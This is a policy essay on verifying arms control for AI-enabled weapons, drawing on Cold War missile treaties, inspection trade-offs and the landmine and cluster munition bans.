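Each case received a high or low score on two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheap it is to produce more. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because it is usually close to other secrets that an inspection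 could expose.

| Military use is | The technology has | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements in both |
| Hard to distinguish | Few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements in three, including intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology |
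| Easy to distinguish | Many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Some agreement in all, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections, though in three cases only terms imposed on a defeated country |
| Hard to distinguish | Many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". In this case, a state needs intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would reveal too much. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban to include the American space shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed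 to verify a ban could expose military and civilian secrets.

Nuclear energy shows how inspections of a narrow technology can avoid exposing wider military secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed such inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry but did not mention any wider military danger.

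A technology can also become easier to limit. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the changes in the rockets themselves. Both probably helped. The changes in the rockets suggest that governments could make some AI-enabled weapons easier to check by building or basing them differently.

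The case counts suggest that distinguishability matters more than integration. All 18 easily distinguished cases produced some kind of agreement, compared with four of the other 11. This comparison is crude, however, because it gives a term imposed on a defeated enemy the same weight as an inspected treaty.

There are also reasons to doubt the scoring. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet put only the biological weapons in the dead zone. Knowing which treaty had inspectors may have influenced that choice. They also count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although governments had little reason to want such an agreement.

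They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian AI will look alike, and that any difference will be in source code, which states will refuse to show because their other weapons and products use the same methods. They suggest that states regulate what AI systems do instead of who has them, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

This forecast is reasonable for AI as a whole, but their own study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, which is mostly what AI does. Applying the two measures to particular AI-enabled systems is more useful.

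### Where five AI-enabled systems fall

Vaynman and Volpe scored drones and submarines in general but none of the five systems below, so these placements are inferences from their method. The method also needs adjusting because it compares military with civilian use, whereas a treaty on AI may have to distinguish a permitted military system from a forbidden one that looks identical.

| System | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | How widely is it used? | Likely position |
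|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | No | Very widely | Dead zone |
| Large uncrewed submarines | Mostly, apart from the payload | In several military roles, with few civilian ones | Easy to distinguish, but risky to inspect |
| Nuclear decision support | No | Narrowly | Hard to distinguish, and riskier to inspect than its narrow use suggests |
| Surveillance software | No | Very widely | Dead zone |
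| AI data centres | The building, but not the work inside | Widely, unless a site has a single purpose | Dead zone for most, with better prospects for the largest dedicated sites |

Small drones used in military swarms often share airframes and parts with civilian drones, and their software may be the only evidence of whether they can choose targets without a pilot. To check this, inspectors might have to examine radio links and navigation systems that the owner uses in many other weapons. An enemy could use what the inspectors learned to jam those systems.

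An uncrewed submarine big enough to carry a nuclear weapon needs a large shipyard and has few civilian counterparts, so satellites could probably count most of them in port. But they may share that yard or port with crewed missile submarines, whose secrets are among the most valuable a navy has. A limit on all large uncrewed submarines could be checked without looking inside them, but a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would require a radiation detector at an agreed pier, well away from the crewed submarines. Navies could make inspection easier by basing uncrewed submarines separately from the start.

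**Nuclear decision support.** Software that advises a leader during a nuclear alert may use the same kind of model as an office assistant, and it runs in places that outsiders never see. An inspector in a nuclear command post might learn how to stop a launch order from getting through. Saddam's Special Security Office posed a similar problem, since the people who knew about the weapons also protected him. Vaynman and Volpe's measure understates this risk because it reflects how many other secrets inspectors might find and not how much each one matters. By that measure, inspections should be fairly safe, since the software has only one narrow use.

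Surveillance software that finds missile launchers can also be used for other tasks, such as counting lorries. Inspecting it would reveal what its owner can detect and, more damagingly, what the software misses. The same software may be needed to verify other treaties, so banning it could make limits on missiles harder to check.

**AI data centres.** The classification of data centres is the most disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) agrees that controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed. It is more hopeful about controls on a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. This project would need the very largest data centres, which should set it apart from ordinary civilian work. The economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. A government could also protect its secrets by keeping the project's computers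 separate from those that run military AI.

Daley notes that a large cluster of AI chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at the same time. If so, the separation that Katzke and Futerman rely on would have to be created, probably at some expense. They acknowledge that controls would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with much less computing.

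Katzke and Futerman also argue that checks on such a project could work even if they were far from perfect. They think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that each country would prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to hold back. In the simplified example, this would make *G*, the gain from cheating, very small. If *G* fell from 6 to 1, monitoring of 0.2 would be enough to deter cheating. But this works only if leaders believe winning would be dangerous. A leader who expects victory to bring lasting military superiority would see a very large *G*.

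### Do better sensors and AI analysis help?

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the effect of better violation-detection technology on the prospects for arms control depends on whether the technology works from outside a country or needs that country's permission to come in.

Small satellites help because they observe from orbit. A state would face this surveillance anyway, so using the images to check a treaty exposes nothing more. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 satellites weighing roughly 10 kilograms or less were operating, most of them owned by companies and universities. Commercial images also let a government show others a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

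AI can help check compliance by searching far more pictures than human analysts could, perhaps well enough to keep count of mobile missiles. But software that can count nuclear launchers every day might also guide an attack on them. It would be safer for each side to display its launchers for counting at agreed times and hide them again afterwards.

Inside a country, the key property of a monitoring tool is what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what the tool collects and to prove that the limit is real. A host can decide where a human inspector goes, but not what the inspector looks at or remembers. A fixed camera allows more control because both sides can agree on its view and resolution.

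Using AI to check compliance makes it hard to assure the host state that its secrets are safe. The host cannot tell what an AI system might infer from a few harmless-looking measurements once the inspecting state combines them with its other information. The inspecting state could reassure the host by explaining how the system works, but this could reveal methods similar to those used in its own weapons and intelligence agencies. Even the system's engineers may be unable to explain what a neural network has learned to detect.

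In the simplified example, these effects can cancel out. Satellites that provided 0.3 of the monitoring without inspections raised the ceiling to 0.8, above the floor of 0.6. If AI analysis then made each inspection twice as revealing, *c* would rise to 20 and the ceiling would fall to 0.3 + 5/20 = 0.55, below the floor, so there would again be no deal. If AI instead improved satellite monitoring to more than 0.6, the two states would not need inspectors.

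AI also helps states hide military activity. Researchers have fooled image-recognition software with specially designed stickers, and a similar trick might make the software classify a tank as a delivery van. A government could submit fake satellite pictures with its treaty reports. Analysts would probably detect them, but a delay of a few days while they checked might be enough to conceal a troop movement or a missile test.

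Vaynman concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely and that AI, on balance, makes them less likely. Her conclusion about AI rests on reasoning, because no treaty had yet used AI in inspections. The AI systems she described have improved greatly since 2021, but better systems would help both honest inspectors and spies, so progress alone does not refute her argument. Her conclusion is strongest for systems that inspectors must examine from inside, such as nuclear decision support, and weaker for large objects that satellites can observe, such as uncrewed submarines.

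She recommends that rivals build monitoring tools together so that both understand what the tools can collect. Otherwise, she suggests, arms control may continue to rely mainly on cameras and human observers, because governments know how much those can reveal.

### Problems that make each other worse

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept, since the science did not settle how many were enough. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

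Daley uses this episode to argue that AI verification faces several problems at once, and that solving one can worsen another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. A technical body governed jointly by the two countries would check compliance by comparing reports on each side's chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation. Those reports might also show how often a laboratory ran experiments, or how reliable a country's computers were. A government would have to consider what its rival could infer from the reports today and what a better AI system might extract from the stored data years later.

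Fear of spying would lead governments to share less information, leaving more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would bring back the fear of spying. More efficient training methods might also let a laboratory build a dangerous model without crossing the declared threshold, which would give opponents another argument.

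Daley's account is plausible but untested, since no such agreement exists. The cycle can also run in reverse. In the 1980s American negotiators asked for less access, which made inspections safer, and both governments then accepted the remaining doubt. Accepting doubt was easier with missiles because a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance much, whereas one hidden training run might if it produced a model far ahead of its rivals.

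Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the equipment itself to separate proof of compliance from all other information, and for the inspected state to be able to check what its rival collected and kept. The missile factory's sensor did something similar for a physical object. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone could do the same for a large data centre against a hostile government.

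Daley also wants rivals to test possible verification systems together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades on methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. A limit on AI training could go out of date much faster, so he proposes short rounds of testing that laboratories and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

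## Whether early or partial agreements lead to stronger ones

Like many proposals for AI-enabled weapons, Daley's plan for early testing relies on path dependence, meaning that early choices make later ones easier or harder. Supporters of confidence-building measures expect hotlines and exchanges to make limits easier to agree on later. Advocates of binding law argue that delay makes a weapon harder to ban, and that a treaty can change how great powers behave even if they never join. The history of nuclear arms control, landmines and cluster munitions partly supports each of these claims, but less than their proponents suggest.

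### What followed the hotline of 1963

In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Bugos (2023) argues for starting with informal steps. She thinks governments could set up crisis channels and agree on definitions for AI and other new military technologies within about five years. Those steps could provide a basis for more formal agreements, which might take ten years or longer.

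War on the Rocks traces a long sequence of such steps that began in the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

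Over fifty years, one channel did lead to another, but none of them limited a weapon. In June 1967, for example, the hotline had just carried messages about the war in the Middle East when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed him to open talks on strategic arms. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject every time. The Soviet Union was in the middle of a huge missile build-up, and its leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up.

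In other cases the dates are too close together for the informal step to have caused the formal one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 and their first agreement limiting strategic missiles the next day. Both resulted from the same improvement in relations. They agreed to set up risk-reduction centres three months before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which negotiators had already been working on for years. The centres then carried the notifications that the treaty required, so they helped put the limit into effect after governments had agreed to it.

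The best evidence for Bugos's view comes from Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give each other notice of large military exercises. An agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986 made much fuller notice compulsory and allowed inspectors to visit exercises at short notice, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. A year later, the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile bases. Experience with inspections of exercises may well have made inspections of missile bases less alarming. But a decade of notices had not led to any inspections when Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The earlier measures probably gave a leader who wanted agreement something to build on, but there is little sign that they made anyone want agreement.

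The Vienna Document, a voluntary measure which grew out of these measures, suggests the same. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information under it and suspended its participation in New START, a binding treaty. We would expect both agreements to break down together if they depended on relations between the governments.

The risk-reduction centres have proved more durable. Before Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, it used them to give the United States about half an hour's notice. Russia had a strong interest in preventing American officers from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack.

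This history supports confidence-building much more as protection against accidents than as a route to limits. A bad year between Washington and Beijing would be a good test of whether early steps on AI can lead to limits. If officials who run the planned channel for AI incidents keep meeting through a trade dispute, and negotiators later use the definitions those officials worked out, the channel will have made its own contribution to further agreement. If talks about limits advance only when relations improve, the channel is probably a result of better relations and not a cause of further agreement.

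### From SALT to START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. They began a series of agreements that continued with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and ended, for now, with New START.

| Signed | Agreement | Main limits on each side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | SALT I | A freeze on missile launchers, with no limit on warheads | Ran for five years |
| 1979 | SALT II | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | Never ratified, but both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
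| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads, and no multiple warheads on land-based missiles | Never took effect |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

Later negotiators learned from earlier ones. SALT I barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and the later treaties kept that rule. SALT II treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. This helped with the problem of counting warheads that nobody could see, which START's negotiators also faced.

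The timing of the agreements depended on politics. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The START talks opened in 1982 and broke down at the end of 1983, as American missiles were arriving in Europe. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Earlier agreements therefore seem to have shaped START's terms, while the end of the Cold War mostly explains how far-reaching they were.

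A weak first agreement can also damage the next one. By Kieninger's figures, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based launchers and 740 on submarines, compared with 1,054 and 656 for the United States. The White House could point out that American missiles carried more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700. But Marshall Wright, an official who dealt with Congress, warned that many people would ask why the United States was allowed fewer launchers. The administration could answer that the Soviet Union had been building missiles while the United States had not, but he expected that answer to fail with about 95 per cent of the public. The unequal limits gave critics of Soviet-American détente an easy argument. Those critics gained strength over the next few years, and President Ford did not complete SALT II before the 1976 election, though the unequal limits were not the only reason.

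### How multiple warheads escaped the 1972 limits

SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. In August 1968 the United States had begun testing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which release several warheads that each fly to a different target. With these missiles it could double or triple its warheads without building new silos.

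In 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated what would happen if the Soviet Union also put several warheads on each missile. By 1978, the Soviet Union might have 400 heavy missiles with eight warheads each, or 3,200 warheads in total. With one warhead each, those missiles could destroy at most 400 of the 1,054 American missiles in silos. With eight each, the Soviet Union could aim three warheads at every American silo. If both sides had such missiles, each side's missiles would be more effective in a first strike and more tempting to attack first.

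American officials understood this at the time, and for about two years a verifiable ban was achievable. Satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests of MIRVs. Once a country had finished testing, however, outside observers couldn't tell whether a missile in a silo carried one warhead or several, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. By June 1969 the United States had carried out seven tests of its land-based version and planned another 21 over the next year.

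Gerard Smith, who ran the agency and led the American delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by freezing their launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. Even two aides to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, came to support the idea, but Nixon forbade Smith to put it to the Soviet Union.

Nixon and Kissinger wanted extra warheads on missiles because they were a cheap way to regain a lead. The Vietnam War had left little money or public support for building more missiles. They assumed that American technology would stay ahead. They also wanted an agreement before the 1972 presidential campaign and cared little about its details, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the career of the negotiator Paul Nitze.

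Congress was pressing for a ban, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each proposal favored the side that made it, because the United States had nearly finished testing and the Soviet Union had not begun. John McCloy, who chaired a committee advising the president on arms control, warned Nixon that June that a ban would probably not be negotiable later if it was separated from the rest of the package. The United States completed its tests that summer, and Moscow would then no longer accept a ban on testing alone.

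The American lead did not last long. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American intelligence analysts projected that it would have 14,000 by the mid-1980s, but the real number was less than half that. Kissinger now wanted the limits he had helped to prevent. In May 1973 he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to accept a freeze that would have kept MIRVs off Soviet land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger told a colleague that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Ford and Brezhnev settled on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which was more than either country had.

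Kieninger calls this a self-defeating mistake. His American documents support his account of American motives, but they cannot establish that the Soviet Union would have accepted a MIRV ban in 1969. The Soviet delegation never raised the subject in the first talks, and the CIA had already seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. Because the Soviet Union was behind, it had some reason to refuse a freeze. Johnson had authorised the American programme in 1965, before SALT I, but the agreement's freeze on launchers made adding warheads the obvious way to expand a force. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

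### Why the later ban failed

In January 1993, more than twenty years after SALT I, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. By then Russia kept more than half of its strategic warheads on such missiles. To comply and still have as many warheads as the treaty allowed, it would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles, which it could not afford. The United States kept a much larger share of its warheads on submarines, whose missiles could still carry multiple warheads under the treaty. Many members of the Russian parliament thought the bargain unfair.

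The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament waited until 2000, partly out of anger at NATO's enlargement and its bombing of Yugoslavia, and approved it on the condition that the United States stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II. The United States still cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, while Russia kept building new missiles that carry several.

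Delay had made the ban much more expensive for Russia, but it is hard to say whether the expense alone would have stopped the ban. A Russian parliament that trusted the United States more might have accepted the cost. Countries can also still limit or eliminate a weapon after a delay. START I cut the number of deployed warheads even though both countries had depended on MIRVs for years, and the 1987 treaty eliminated the three-warhead SS-20 after it had been in service for years.

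### What the missile case implies for AI

Advocates of binding law can fairly cite MIRVs, because a ban would have required the least sacrifice and been easiest to check before either side had finished testing. Those who put verification first can cite them too, because the chance for a ban disappeared once the warheads were hidden inside missiles, where satellites could not see them.

The closest parallel to MIRVs is a large uncrewed submarine or bomber built to carry nuclear weapons. Rivals would have some chance of seeing its trials, and few countries could build one. States other than Russia could still agree to a ban before they had any such weapons to give up. The parallel is much weaker for a warning program or software that advises a president. Engineers can train and test such software indoors, so there may never be a period when outsiders can easily check for it. For small drones,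 the war in Ukraine has already used up much of the time for an early agreement. Dozens of countries and armed groups can also build an autonomous drone, whereas two governments could have stopped MIRVs by themselves.

SALT I also gives negotiators reason not to accept a partial treaty on the assumption that a fuller one will follow. A rule against drones that choose people as targets might lead armies to work harder on software that chooses the targets and leaves an officer to click "approve". Armies want that software anyway, so the treaty would be only part of the reason. Negotiators should still ask what their text leaves unrestricted, and whether a rival would gain by developing it. A clause requiring a review when the parties field new kinds of system would help a little, provided the parties still wanted limits by then.

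How governments' positions change after they buy autonomous weapons would show how much delay matters. Suppose that, before the Geneva experts report in 2028, several countries that now support a treaty deploy drones that choose their own targets. If those countries then turn against the treaty and similar countries without the drones do not, dependence on the weapon is a likely explanation. Ukraine would be especially informative, because it was at least open to a new protocol in November and probably has more to lose from a ban with each year that passes.

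### Outside the landmine treaty

The claim that a treaty can influence countries outside it rests mainly on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, saying it still needed mines in Korea, but for more than twenty years it behaved almost like a member. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the country made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and sent none abroad until 2024. It also gave more money for mine clearance than anyone else.

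The treaty only partly explains American restraint. Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and President Clinton was an early supporter of a ban. Both the restraint and the treaty grew out of revulsion at mines and the campaign to ban them. The treaty may have prolonged the restraint, since American forces were fighting beside allies who had joined it and could not help lay mines. But the United States gave up little by holding back in Afghanistan or Iraq, where its enemies had no armoured columns to stop.

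American restraint ended when mines became more useful. President Biden supplied them to Ukraine in late 2024, and a December 2025 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on their use by American forces. The latest Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, cites images suggesting that American forces scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Those were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. Russia, which also stayed out of the treaty and has the world's largest stockpile, has mined Ukraine extensively, and nothing suggests that the treaty restrained it.

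Casualties are a poor measure of what the treaty has achieved. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about half of these casualties were in two countries that had not joined the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). In Syria, many were people returning home to land mined years earlier.

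### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone touches them. The 2008 treaty that bans them has 112 parties. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after it joined, and says that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which held 179 million small bombs. That is an excellent record, even considering that countries with little need for a weapon are the most likely to give it up.

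Among states outside the treaty, the record resembles that of landmines. Israel, which is not a member, has resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year contract with the Pentagon, after announcing in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. A supporter of the treaty could reasonably have taken that halt as a sign of the treaty's influence. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and in 2026 the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans to send more (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, all used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026.

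The mine treaty at first helped governments that wanted a ban on cluster munitions. They copied the method that had worked for mines, which was to hold a separate conference of supporters. More recently, the cluster munitions treaty may have influenced the mine treaty.

### Why five European countries left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, it was the first state to renounce a global humanitarian treaty, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well. The three Baltic states had left by 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Lebanon joined the landmine treaty during a conflict, and 162 countries are now members, according to Human Rights Watch's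 *Landmines* (2026).

ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, explains why Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they did. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore cannot lawfully leave while it is at war. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members say it cannot do. It has also been making mines and dropping them from drones. Russia's neighbours saw this and left while they still lawfully could. The clause was meant to hold members to the ban during a war, but it gave the most threatened ones a reason to leave before one started.

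The five withdrawing countries also had a military reason, because dense minefields in a Russian defensive line more than 800 kilometres long had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). For at least these two countries, the plans seem to cast doubt on a ReliefWeb analysis which argued that the withdrawals were more about showing resolve than about adding a new means of defence.

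All five countries that left border Russia, and that common threat explains the sequence of exits well enough, though Lithuania's first exit may have made the later ones less shocking. If countries far from Russia began to leave, that would be better evidence that one withdrawal encourages another.

This record supports both advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons and those who put military competition first. A treaty would probably bind most of the countries that joined, and might restrain a democracy outside it while the weapon was of little use. It would be weakest where a member faced a great power that had not joined. Scharre and Lamberth note Crootof's view that an existing treaty makes later restraint easier unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. Autonomous drones are already more valuable to most armies than mines, and they are still improving, so Estonia or Poland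 would have more reason to leave a treaty on drones than they had to leave the one on mines. They would have less reason to leave a ban that covered only drones that hunt people and let countries defend themselves with drones that attack vehicles.

Neither treaty dealt with a weapon that a great power considered essential to its nuclear deterrent, so we can't learn much from them about warning software or the tracking of mobile missiles. On drones, the most useful evidence would be a decision in a country outside a future treaty to give up sales or a military advantage. For example, an American or Turkish manufacturer might drop a product because its customers had joined the treaty, or an army might keep a person in charge of targeting even when jamming made that a serious handicap. American restraint on landmines lasted for more than two decades before a war seriously tested it, so a few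 years of restraint after an autonomous weapons treaty would prove very little.
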